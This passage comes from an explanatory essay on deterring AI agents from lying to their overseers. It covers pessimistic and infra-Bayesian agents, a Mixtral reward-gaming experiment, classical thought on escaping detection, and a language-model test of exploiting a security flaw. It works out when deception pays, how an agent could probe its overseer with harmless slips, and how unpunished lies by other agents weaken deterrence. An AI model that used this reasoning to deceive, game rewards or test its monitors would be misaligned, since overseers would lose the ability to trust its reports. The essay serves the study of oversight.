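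Their theorem reverses the argument about the twin. When something simple and unprecedented happens, a careful imitator cannot rule out that people would now behave differently, so it gives some probability to almost any simple behaviour. The pessimistic agent sees these possibilities as dangers to avoid, but a reward-seeking agent can take them as permission to adopt a new behaviour. It is penalised once for switching to that behaviour and can then continue with little further penalty.

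Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a KL divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher in about 89 per cent of comparisons. The silence was not a lie, and the researchers did not test the theory's assumption that the most rewarding strategies are usually simple. But the result shows that an agent can stay within a limit on KL divergence and still behave in ways that human teachers hardly ever would.

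Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. If any of the imitator's top models assigns zero probability to the mentor lying in some situation, the penalty for lying there is infinite. But the models may differ so much that no action is left, and the agent must then ask for help. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator, and they expect the restriction to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

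A separate program could also apply the pessimism. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare their proposal to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If three equally credible members put the chance that a report will deceive someone at 1, 2 and 60 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, but only the highest figure is certain not to be below the correct member's estimate. A guardrail that blocks reports using that figure does not depend on what the agent wants or fears. It still has to give the true theory some prior probability, and it needs data to learn what counts as harm.

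### An imagined loss in place of the worst model

The most recent agent in this line, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), is an ordinary Bayesian agent rather than one that takes a minimum over models. It believes that rewards can fall as low as −*L*, a very large loss, although they always lie between 0 and 1. The agent soon learns to expect good rewards, and then sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below.

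If the agent gives probability *q* to receiving a reward of −*L* forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*. With *L* at one million, a probability of about two in a million is enough for the agent to bring in the mentor. The reward here never exceeds 1, unlike the prizes in the earlier examples, so a single fixed penalty can outweigh any prize.

The resulting guarantee is stronger than the one from 2020. If *L* is large enough relative to the complexity of *E*, the agent is certain never to be the first to cause *E*. The proof of this guarantee also doesn't assume that the true world is among the agent's models, although the proof that the agent performs well does.

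Under the paper's formula, the protection also weakens quickly as unpunished lies accumulate. Preventing the tenth lie takes an *L* about 120 times as large as preventing the first, and preventing the hundredth takes one about 4,400 times as large. For any fixed *L*, the guarantee no longer holds after enough unpunished lies.

A larger *L* also means more interruptions. The expected number of times the mentor has to step in for safety is finite, but its upper limit grows in proportion to *L*. If *L* is one million, the true world has a prior probability of 0.1 and rewards lose 1 per cent of their value with each step of delay, the limit is about 230 million.

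Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute their agent exactly, that it avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and that its safety depends on mentors who never cause the harm themselves. The agent might also build a successor without the imagined loss, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. Creating a successor could count as an unprecedented event. But an agent that writes software may launch new programs every day, so the event would need a fairly specific description to count as new, and a longer description requires a larger *L*.

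## How an infra-Bayesian agent weighs detection

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world, so unlike Cohen and Hutter's proof, it doesn't require any of the agent's models to be exactly right. An infra-Bayesian agent can think it possible that its overseer catches every lie and still choose to lie, because it also considers how much weight to give that possibility.

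### Hypotheses that leave matters open

An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. One hypothesis might be that every second digit is zero. The set then contains every distribution for which this is true, whatever happens to the other digits, so the agent can learn the pattern even if no computer could predict the rest of the sequence. Similarly, a hypothesis about an overseer could specify that nobody checks reports on Sundays and leave the other six days open.

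The sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in a set is also in the set. When the only question is whether the overseer detects a lie, a convex set is a range of detection probabilities, such as 0 to 0.02.

The agent values a plan in two steps. Within each hypothesis *h* it takes the plan's lowest expected value, as in maxmin expected utility. It then averages these values across hypotheses, using an ordinary prior that gives each hypothesis a weight *w*<sub>*h*</sub>:

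*V*(plan) = sum over *h* of *w*<sub>*h*</sub> × (min over *P* in *h* of E<sub>*P*</sub>[*u*]).

Researchers often describe the first step as a game against an imagined adversary called Murphy, who picks the worst distribution in each set. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a 2023 post by David Matolcsi, gives a simplified introduction in which the agent assumes a malevolent deity controls the world. Murphy can only choose from the distributions in each hypothesis, so the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. If one hypothesis puts the chance of a server fire this year at no more than one in a million, Murphy cannot make a fire likely under it. An agent that gives that hypothesis nearly all the weight will hardly worry about fires.

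### One lie under two hypotheses

Suppose the agent in the running example, with the original payoffs of 10, 100 and −100, has two hypotheses about its overseer. Hypothesis A has weight *w* and puts the detection probability at no more than 0.02. Hypothesis B has the remaining weight and allows any detection probability from 0 to 1.

The worst case under A is a detection probability of 0.02, which makes the lie worth 96. The worst case under B is certain detection, which makes it worth −100. The value of lying is therefore

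96*w* − 100(1 − *w*) = 196*w* − 100.

Honesty is worth 10 under both hypotheses, so the agent lies when the lie is worth more than 10, which happens once *w* exceeds about 0.56. The lie is worth −2 at *w* = 0.5, where the agent is honest, and 76.4 at *w* = 0.9, where it lies.

Another way to do the calculation is to merge the two hypotheses into one set by taking one distribution from each and averaging them with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. The highest detection probability in the merged set is 0.02*w* + (1 − *w*). When *w* is 0.56, this is 0.45, the threshold from the earlier sections. For a single choice like this one, the agent behaves like a maxmin expected utility agent whose highest detection probability depends on the weight it gives B.

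That probability is below 1 whenever A has any weight, so exposure is not a dominant deterrent. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, the agent lies when the prize is more than about 124. If A has a weight of only 0.01, the prize must be more than about 11,100 for the agent to lie.

If the designers had instead put both possibilities into one hypothesis without weights, the agent would refuse to lie, however large the prize. Every detection probability that A allows is also in B, so the combined hypothesis is B. An infra-Bayesian agent's honesty can therefore depend on whether its uncertainty about detection is contained in one hypothesis or split between two weighted ones.

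### When a hypothesis drops out

So far, honesty has been safe under both hypotheses. Suppose B also leaves open how the overseer treats honest agents, so that an honest report may end in punishment at −100. The values are now:

- honesty: 10*w* − 100(1 − *w*)
- lying: 96*w* − 100(1 − *w*)

The second term is the same in both, so lying is better by 86*w*, and the agent lies whenever *w* is above zero. It lies even if it gives B a weight of 0.99. Both options are equally bad under B, so B doesn't affect the choice.

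Discussions of infra-Bayesianism often illustrate this with a meteor. An agent playing a gambling game gives 95 per cent weight to the hypothesis that the game will continue as normal, and 5 per cent to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including a meteor that kills the agent whatever it does. The meteor lowers the value of every bet by the same amount, so the agent bets as it would if the game were certain to continue. A hypothesis under which everything turns out wonderfully whatever the agent does would not affect its bets either.

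This is usually an advantage. The maximin agent discussed earlier could no longer choose between honesty and lying once it took seriously the possibility of a fire destroying its server. An infra-Bayesian agent with a separate hypothesis for the fire can ignore it and decide on other grounds. But the agent also ignores a deeply suspicious view of the overseer in the same way, and in this example only that view made lying look dangerous.

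A hypothesis has no effect on the agent's choice only if its worst cases for honesty and lying are exactly equal. Someone who thought a meteor might be on its way could still phone their parents, because the call would matter a great deal if the meteor came and they would lose little by calling if it didn't. In the same way, B still affects the choice if it limits how often the overseer punishes honest agents. If *f* is the highest false-accusation rate that B allows, honesty is better than lying by 110(1 − *f*) under B, while lying is better by 86 under A.

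| Highest false-accusation rate under B | Agent lies if A's weight is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 |

Evidence that protects an honest agent can therefore restore the deterrent. Suppose A has a weight of 0.3, and B allows a false-accusation rate of up to 0.9 for a report without a log but only 0.1 for a report with a full log. Lying is worth −41.2 and an honest report without a log is worth −59.3, so an agent that has no log lies. An honest report with a full log is worth 2.3, so an agent that can attach one tells the truth. This is good support for the premise about legible conduct, as long as a liar cannot forge the log.

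### Remembering what might have happened

An agent also has to revise its hypotheses as it learns. Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent can abandon its own plan if it uses the obvious method, which is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set separately and then assume the worst among the results. The best plan may accept a poor result in one situation because it does well in another. If the agent finds itself in the first situation and stops considering the second, it no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

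Suppose a coin decides whether the software-testing agent writes a report today or does routine work. The agent has a single hypothesis, which leaves open whether its overseer is careful or careless. A careful overseer catches every lie and rewards routine work with 150. A careless one catches nothing and gives no reward for routine work. Before the coin lands, the agent's plans have these expected values:

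| Plan | Careful overseer | Careless overseer | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest if asked to report | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Lie if asked to report | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The agent plans to lie. The coin then lands, and the agent has to write a report. If it now forgets about the routine work, lying gives −100 at worst and honesty gives 10, so it changes its mind and tells the truth.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by storing two extra numbers with each distribution. One is the probability that the distribution assigned to what the agent has observed, which is 0.5 here for both overseers. The other is the expected value from the situations that did not occur, weighted by their probability, which is 75 for the careful overseer and 0 for the careless one. With a careful overseer, the lie therefore scores 0.5 × (−100) + 75 = 25, as before, and the agent lies as planned.

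An infra-Bayesian agent guards against the worst total outcome across all the situations it could have faced, not just the worst outcome from here on. In this example, a careful overseer would have been generous on a different day, so the agent gives more weight to the possibility that the overseer is careless. When honesty guarantees 10, counting the value from that other day can change the agent's choice from honesty to lying. It can't do the reverse, because if the worst case of lying is already better than 10, lying is better under every distribution in the set, and adding the same amount to both options under each distribution doesn't change that.

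### Overseers that predict what the agent will do

Many overseers respond to what they expect an agent to do. They may have tested copies of it, read its code or watched it for years. Newcomb's problem is the standard example of this. Omega, the predictor that bet against Bob and Ingrid earlier, offers the agent a choice between taking the first of two boxes and taking both. The first box contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second contains $1,000. Agents that take only the first box leave with $1 million and agents that take both leave with $1,000, even though the contents are already fixed and taking both seems to bring an extra $1,000.

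An ordinary hypothesis describes only how the world responds to actions, so it cannot directly express that someone already knows which action the agent will take. Kosoy and Appel let Omega predict anything, but add a rule that the agent receives infinite reward if the prediction ever proves false. The agent never observes a false prediction, so its experience doesn't contradict this rule. Murphy always picks the worst case for the agent, so Murphy never picks a false prediction. The agent therefore plans as if Omega will be right, and takes one box.

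Kosoy said on AXRP that the infinite reward began as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. The empty set represents something impossible, and the minimum over it counts as infinite. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in Gelb's series on the theory, uses distributions whose probabilities can add up to less than one.

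The same method works for an overseer that predicts each report and checks only the ones it expects to be false:

| | Overseer predicts honesty | Overseer predicts a lie | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest | 10 | impossible | 10 |
| Agent lies | impossible | −100 | −100 |

The agent is honest whatever the prize, although the overseer never checks anything. An agent that treated the overseer's decision as settled would lie if it thought a check was unlikely. The overseer's ability to predict also solves a problem from the inspection game, where an honest agent gave its overseer a reason to stop checking and could then conclude that lying was safe. An overseer that predicts the agent's policy would start checking again as soon as the agent planned to lie.

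If the predictions are right with probability *α*, the lie is worth 100 − 200*α*, and the agent is honest when *α* is above 0.45. With a prize of 1,000, *α* has to be above 0.9. An overseer that punishes agents based on its prediction, without checking the report, will also punish some honest ones. In that case, with the original payoffs, *α* has to be above about 0.65 for the agent to be honest.

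This method cannot handle one kind of prediction. Suppose the overseer lets the agent work unsupervised only if it predicts that the agent would be honest. Supervised work brings a reward of 10. Unsupervised work brings 50 to an honest agent and 100 to a liar. If the predictions are always right, a trustworthy agent gets 50 and an untrustworthy one gets 10. But Murphy can have the overseer predict that a trustworthy agent would lie. The agent then stays under supervision, so the prediction is never tested. Both policies have a worst case of 10, so the agent has no reason to be trustworthy.

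This case violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudo-causality, which requires that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. The overseer can meet the condition by granting unsupervised work at random one time in a hundred, whatever it predicts. A wrong prediction about a trustworthy agent would then sometimes be exposed, so Murphy cannot use it. Trustworthiness is now worth 50, and planning to lie is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9.

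### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on several problems, most of them bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without knowing how much reward each one tends to give. The program stores only the distributions at the corners of each set, because the worst case is always at a corner. When each set contained a single distribution, the agent made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian one, as the theory predicts.

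In a second problem, an unknown process reset each arm's chance of reward before every round, keeping it between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had given more reward for a long time, because the process might have lowered that arm's chance of reward once the agent switched. A Bayesian agent's choice depended on its prior, although a uniform prior would also have led it to the second arm.

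Another experiment used a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the other. Taking only the closed box is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent switched at that threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. An agent facing a real overseer would have to learn how accurate the overseer's predictions were.

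The experiment closest to lying involved a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite figure. Regret here is relative to the best policy for the world the agent was in. These are the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently rated highest:

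| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution helped a great deal when the Bayesian agent had badly underestimated the danger, and made no difference when the Bayesian agent's estimate was right. In mostly safe worlds, caution hurt performance because the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better arm to guard against a trap that was rarely there. A second Bayesian method, which explores by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses, did almost as badly as the first when it underestimated the risk.

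The trapped arm resembles a lie that usually works but sometimes ends in disaster. However, the researchers combined safe and risky worlds without weighting them, which is like giving the agent only hypothesis B. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an agent would do if it could weigh B against a more reassuring hypothesis. None of the tasks involved making statements to an overseer, so none tested deception. The program also handles only problems that have a few outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and in which one choice doesn't affect the next. An agent that could lose an overseer's trust over time would need a more general version.

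### What the guarantees allow

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves limits on an infra-Bayesian learner's regret, or total shortfall, for a large class of bandit problems. Under these limits, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case in which a learner achieves nearly the best possible rate and runs in a reasonable time. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so after a hundred times as many rounds the average shortfall is about a tenth as large. The paper also shows that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, which means no efficient method can solve every case of these problems unless P equals NP.

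Regret in these results measures how far the agent falls short of the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. This standard is lenient because it stays the same even if the real world is much better than the worst case. In the running example, if B is true and honesty is safe, the standard is 10 per report. An agent could lie in every report until the overseer first catches it, and be honest from then on. Each successful lie would put it 90 ahead of the standard, and the one that fails would put it 110 behind. Its total regret could never exceed 110, however many reports it wrote, so it would satisfy the guarantee. A proof of low regret therefore doesn't show that an agent will be honest before someone catches it.

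The guarantees also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If a caught lie led to permanent shutdown, the agent could not learn from it. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls an action with irreversible consequences a trap and notes that neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory handles traps well. The theory therefore covers the most frightening sanctions, such as permanent shutdown, least well.

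Matolcsi mainly criticizes the guarantees for remaining weak even without traps. In his example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its hypotheses explains this good luck. Murphy would never have allowed it, so the worst-case guarantee places no limit on what the agent does next, and it might touch the stove.

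The same thing could happen with lying. Suppose the agent has learned that its overseer catches every false report, but its hypothesis allows any other income of zero or more. The standard is 10 per round. Now the agent starts receiving an unexplained extra 200 each round. A policy that responds to every such windfall with a lie brings in 200 − 100 = 100 per round, far above the standard, even though the overseer catches every lie. Murphy has no reason to exploit this flaw, because the windfall is larger than the penalty for the lie.

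A more detailed hypothesis would close this gap. If the agent also had a hypothesis under which its other income was always at least 150, the standard would rise to 160, and a policy that earned 100 would fall short. Matolcsi gives a mathematical example of the same effect and concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on ordinary learning theory. But he doubts that an agent smaller than its world could hold enough detailed hypotheses. He also considers a hypothesis that limits the agent's average bad luck. A longer run of bad luck could refute a limit over any fixed period, and a limit over the agent's whole lifetime would take much of that lifetime to test.

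In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Kosoy called it plausible that some set of hypotheses is both rich enough and practical to compute with, since fairly simple deep-learning methods already work well across many subjects. She added that an agent could represent complicated hypotheses as symbols, as people seem to do, instead of working through each one in full. She also argued that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, and that early chemists must have looked just as foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned its hand many times and had nothing left to find out.

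Kosoy accepted that low regret alone does not rule out touching the stove. She suggested that natural learning methods would still avoid it, because they pick a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follow the best policy for it. An agent using such a method would touch the stove only if the best policy for some plausible hypothesis included doing so. She also tried to define a stricter standard, based on policies that remain best when a little random noise is added to the world. She withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true while no single policy is best for both.

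Her defence is less reassuring when the example is lying rather than a stove, because lying is the best choice under hypothesis A. Learning methods of this kind are usually optimistic about which hypothesis is true, even though they assume the worst within each one. The method that Kosoy and Pathak analyse, for example, picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward according to estimates that deliberately err on the high side. An agent that applied the same principle to the running example would act on A, whatever its prior weight on A, because the value is 96 under A and only 10 under B. It would lie until the overseer had caught it often enough to discredit A. This might not take long, since under A the chance of two detections in two lies is at most 0.04 per cent.

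Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove now and then. With a rich enough set of hypotheses, there is always some way touching it could help, so the agent can never finish exploring. An overseer would have to expect such an agent to try lying occasionally, even after years of honest reports.

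## When confidence of escape removes the deterrent

The argument's second premise is that the agent cannot be certain its overseer will miss a lie. Philosophers have debated since antiquity whether anyone can be confident enough of escape to stop fearing punishment, and what such a person would have reason to do. They usually had human wrongdoers in mind.

### The ring of Gyges and the fear of discovery

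In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon concludes that people are just only because they have to be, and that anyone who thinks he can safely act unjustly will act unjustly.

After discovering the ring's power, Gyges tests it several times before going to court, and it works every time. These tests are safe because turning a ring is not a crime. An AI agent could similarly test its overseer without telling a lie, for example by misnumbering a page and seeing whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the agent has learned something about how closely the overseer reads, although a careful overseer might also ignore a harmless slip.

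Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines*, denied that a secret wrongdoer could ever feel so safe. Even someone who has escaped ten thousand times, he wrote, cannot be sure of remaining undiscovered for the rest of his life. This is very close to the second premise. But Epicurus also held that injustice is bad only because of the fear of discovery it brings, and a wrongdoer suffers that fear whether or not anyone catches him. In the running example, an undetected lie would still be worse than honesty if worrying about it reduced its value to the agent by more than 90. For the formal agents described so far, the risk of exposure affects which option they choose, but a lie that succeeds is still worth the full 100.

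Ancient critics asked what Epicurus's wise man would do if he were certain to escape detection. Clement of Alexandria, in a passage collected on the website EpicureanFriends, reports Epicurus's view that a wise man would not wrong anyone for gain, because he could not persuade himself that he would escape detection. Clement concluded that the wise man would do wrong if he knew that nobody would find out. According to Plutarch, Epicurus raised the question himself in a lost work, and replied only that it was difficult to give an unqualified answer. Plutarch, a Platonist hostile to the Epicureans, took this as a yes that Epicurus did not want to admit.

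An agent that avoids lying only because it fears exposure loses that deterrent once it is confident it won't be caught. The maximin agent in the inspection game likewise began to lie when it concluded that there would be no checks.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes discussed a similar challenge in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a character called the Foole claims that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever this benefits the person breaking it. Hobbes answers that an action that can be expected to destroy the person who takes it is unwise, even if unforeseeable luck makes it turn out well. People need allies to survive, and a society will keep someone who breaks agreements only if it misjudges him, which Hobbes thought nobody could reasonably count on.

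*Hobbes IV* (2008), a set of lecture notes by the philosopher Stephen Darwall, offers two readings of this reply. Darwall first suggests that Hobbes was thinking about expected benefit. Breaking an agreement may turn out well, but it never looks worthwhile on the evidence available beforehand. On the second reading, from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, people facing high enough stakes and poor evidence do better to follow a fixed rule than to judge each case themselves. The rule is to keep their agreements unless doing so threatens their lives. Darwall compares the situation to playing Russian roulette for prizes, using a gun with a very large number of barrels.

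Kavka's reading draws on a principle of disaster avoidance. When probabilities are too unreliable to support a calculation of expected value, a person should choose the option least likely to end in disaster. In the running example, if −100 is the disaster and an honest report can never lead to it, the agent reports honestly whatever the prize, as it would under maximin. The two principles differ when the overseer sometimes punishes honest agents by mistake. Honesty and lying are then equally bad under maximin, but honesty is still better under disaster avoidance as long as the agent thinks a false accusation is less likely than detection. If the agent comes to believe that a well-prepared lie is less likely to be punished than an honest report, it should lie under disaster avoidance.

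A fixed rule against lying can be better than judging each case. An agent might lie only when it feels sure that the overseer cannot catch it, and be wrong in a proportion *r* of those cases. With the original payoffs, such lies are worth telling as long as *r* is below the usual threshold of 0.45. If the payoff for a caught lie were −10,000, *r* would have to be below 0.009. An agent that doubted its judgement was that accurate would do better never to lie.

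Kavka called cases with vast gains and almost certain escape "platinum opportunities". He accepted that a rule allowing people to cheat in these cases might benefit them more than strict honesty. But he thought people who followed it would be tempted to mistake other cases for platinum opportunities, and that real ones were too rare to make the rule worthwhile. This is a practical argument about fallible people, so it is weaker for an agent that meets millions of opportunities and can estimate accurately which of them are safe.

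### A Foole whom nobody can identify

Hobbes's reply also assumes that people find out who broke the agreement. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf, 2009) removes this assumption by giving the Foole a ring that, like Gyges's, makes him invisible, and can also make him look like someone else. Vanderschraaf argues that many real people come close to having this power. A mugger can wear a disguise on a badly lit street, and a thief can shop with a stolen credit card number. An AI agent could be in a similar position if it were one of a thousand identical copies that all sent reports from the same account.

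One of Vanderschraaf's two replies to the Invisible Foole is that the power of concealment might not last. An overseer that keeps old reports might examine them years later with better tools. If it has a 2 per cent chance each year of discovering a particular lie, the total chance of detection passes 0.45 in the thirtieth year. The lie is then a bad bet in the running example, provided that the agent still exists and cares as much about punishment in thirty years as about punishment today.

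His other reply is that people who can't identify the culprit may stop making agreements with anyone. An overseer could similarly dismiss every copy after finding a false report. An agent that expects to write *n* more reports after this one gets 10 + 10*n* by always being honest. If it lies and the overseer then dismisses all the copies, it gets 100 and nothing afterwards. Honesty is better when *n* is more than 9, even though the overseer never learns which copy lied.

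This kind of punishment has several weaknesses. In Vanderschraaf's version, it follows only after the Invisible Foole has committed enough injustices, so a careful Foole can commit a few without triggering it. It also harms every honest copy, and a copy that expects others to lie has less reason to be honest, because the overseer will soon dismiss it anyway. The punishment also stops deterring the agent once the agent knows it has fewer than nine reports left to write.

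David Hume's "sensible knave", in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, makes better use of such weaknesses than the Foole does. He accepts that honesty is a good general rule but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". He can wait for a safe opportunity to lie instead of having to make each lie safer. Hume's answer relies more on character than on punishment. Hume says that someone who feels no reluctance at the thought of such conduct has lost a considerable motive to virtue. He may well be right, but his answer doesn't help an overseer whose agent never had that motive.

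### Escaping so far and being safe from detection

Epicurus and Glaucon considered different kinds of evidence that a wrongdoer will escape. Epicurus's wrongdoer has a long record of escaping, whereas Glaucon's Gyges also knows why nobody can see him.

A record of ten thousand escapes would be enough to reassure most learners. The formula the coin-flipping learner used earlier gives a 1 in 10,002 chance of detection after that record, so an expected-value maximiser would value the next lie at 99.98. Only a maximin agent would behave as Epicurus predicted, because it judges the lie by its worst result, which is still −100.

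An agent that follows maxmin expected utility falls between these two, and its behaviour depends on how it revises its range of probabilities. One reasonable method is to discard any detection probability under which so many escapes in a row would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. After *n* escapes, the highest probability left is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

This is about 0.45 after five escapes and 0.39 after six. The agent needs only six escapes to conclude that lying is better than honesty.

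These calculations assume that every lie carries the same risk of being caught and that this risk never changes. But an overseer could ignore small lies while it collected evidence for a larger case, or it could install a better detector overnight. An agent that takes these possibilities seriously learns little from its record of escapes, since even ten thousand under last year's monitoring put no upper limit on the risk this year. This argument seems to be the best defence of Epicurus's claim.

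Knowing how detection works can give an agent more confidence than any number of past escapes. For example, the software-testing agent might know that the overseer can check its report only against a log, and that the log has been permanently deleted. It could then rule out exposure before telling its first lie, but only if it was also sure that there were no other copies of the log and no other ways to check the report. Such reasoning can easily go wrong, as it did for the agent in the earlier example that knew of two detection methods and missed a third.

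A practical maximin agent cannot insist on complete certainty, either. It would have to consider every fire and meteor it could imagine, so its designers would probably let it ignore possibilities below some small probability. If that cut-off is 1 in 10,000, a record of ten thousand escapes is just long enough for the agent to ignore detection. It would then lie for any prize above 10. The agent could not build this record itself, since it would have been honest until then, but it could learn of lies that other agents had told.

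### What an honest agent never learns

Xu and colleagues, whose payoffs the running example uses, prove a theorem about which beliefs an agent can keep. They adapt a framework that the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed for cases where every model of the world a person can consider may be wrong. Roughly, a behaviour is an *equilibrium* if it produces evidence that supports beliefs under which that behaviour is best. A behaviour is *rationalisable*, which is a weaker condition, if some belief that fits the evidence would justify it, even though the agent might not settle into it.

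In the model, the agent's belief about the probability of detection must stay within a fixed interval. If the agent lies, it sees how often the overseer catches it, and its belief moves to the true rate, or to the nearest value in the interval if the true rate falls outside. An agent with an interval from 0.1 to 0.6 would settle on 0.3 if that were the true rate, but on 0.6 if the true rate were 0.8. An agent that never lies gets no evidence about how often lies are caught, so every belief in the interval remains as plausible as before.

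What the agent does in the long run depends on where its interval lies relative to the threshold of 0.45:

| Detection probabilities the agent can believe | True rate above 0.45 | True rate below 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | lying is the only equilibrium | lying is the only equilibrium |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | honesty is the only equilibrium, but lying is rationalisable | honesty and lying are both equilibria |
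| 0.9 to 1 | honesty is the only equilibrium | honesty is the only equilibrium |

An agent in the first row lies even if the overseer catches it nine times in ten. The closest it can get to the true detection rate is an estimate of 0.1, so it expects each lie to bring 80 when the true average is −80. An agent in the last row is the structurally pessimistic one described earlier, which reports honestly whatever the true detection rate.

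In the middle row, an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk of being caught. It may believe the risk is 0.6 and stay honest, but it could equally believe the risk is 0.1, in which case it will lie. It will then soon stop if the true rate is 0.8, because the overseer will catch it often, but continue if the true rate is 0.2, because it will find that lying benefits it.

Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.9 does not change the entry for any of the three agents. Xu and colleagues conclude that better detection cannot guarantee honesty unless the agent starts with sufficiently pessimistic beliefs. This seems too strong for the middle agent. If it remembers everything it has seen, and the overseer catches most lies, it can lie only a limited number of times before it has enough evidence to stop for good. By the theorem, an agent's long-run behaviour must be rationalisable, but some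 rationalisable behaviours may not last.

The agent in this model also chooses whatever looks best now, without considering what it might learn. A more patient agent could lie to test its overseer. For instance, an expected-value maximiser with two reports to write might think the detection probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The first lie is worth 0 on average, 10 less than honesty. But if the overseer misses it, the agent's estimate of the risk falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and a second lie is worth 64. If the overseer catches it, the agent reports honestly the second time. Lying first is therefore worth 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 10 = 37 in total, compared with 20 for two honest reports. Uncertainty about detection would not keep such an agent honest for long, unless the overseer shut down any agent it caught.

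### When other agents' lies go unpunished

An agent that follows maxmin expected utility does not run this test. With the same two detection probabilities, it assumes the true one is 0.9, so the first lie is worth −80. It also reports honestly if its range is 0.1 to 0.6, as in the middle row of the table. Because it never lies, it learns nothing about the real risk, and its own experience can never make it less afraid. In this sense, the worst-case rule makes honesty much more stable than it is for the agents that Xu and colleagues describe.

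That stability ends when the agent can watch others lie. Under the 5 per cent method above, the agent stays honest after seeing five lies go unpunished, because the top of its range is just above 0.45. A sixth unpunished lie lowers the top of the range to 0.39, and the agent begins to lie. It could learn of these lies from shared logs, from other copies of itself, or from training data that describes how earlier systems deceived their overseers.

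An overseer can delay this by letting agents know when it catches someone. If it punishes one of the lies that the agent observes, the agent will need to see nine lies, not six, before it discards a detection probability of 0.45. Keeping punishments completely secret could also work. If the agent knows that liars may lose access or rewards without anybody else noticing, it can infer almost nothing from a lack of visible punishment. The overseer is probably worst off when agents can see both the lies and the punishments, and there are few punishments.

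Agents would also have to recognise lies. A false report might be an honest mistake that the overseer chose to forgive, and a report that looks false might be true. An agent that allows for these explanations needs more than six examples. But an agent in a large company might read thousands of reports a day, so it might soon see enough examples even if it needed many more.

### Giving language models a belief about risk

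Xu and colleagues tested their theorem on six language models: two versions of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, the model chose between reporting a security flaw and exploiting it, with the same payoffs as honesty and lying in the running example. The researchers set the true detection rate to eleven values from 0 to 1. At each rate, a model played 50 rounds and could see its choices and results from the previous ten. They repeated this ten times for every combination of model, rate and instructions, for a total of 99,000 choices. They then counted how often the model exploited the flaw in the last 20 rounds.

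They set the models' beliefs through instructions at the start of the game:

| Belief in the instructions | Role | How often the model exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Risk below 10%, rarely revised even after failures | hacker employed to attack the system | nearly always, even when security caught every attempt |
| Risk equal to the observed frequency, but kept between 10% and 60% | uncertain decision-maker | sometimes, and less often as the true rate rose |
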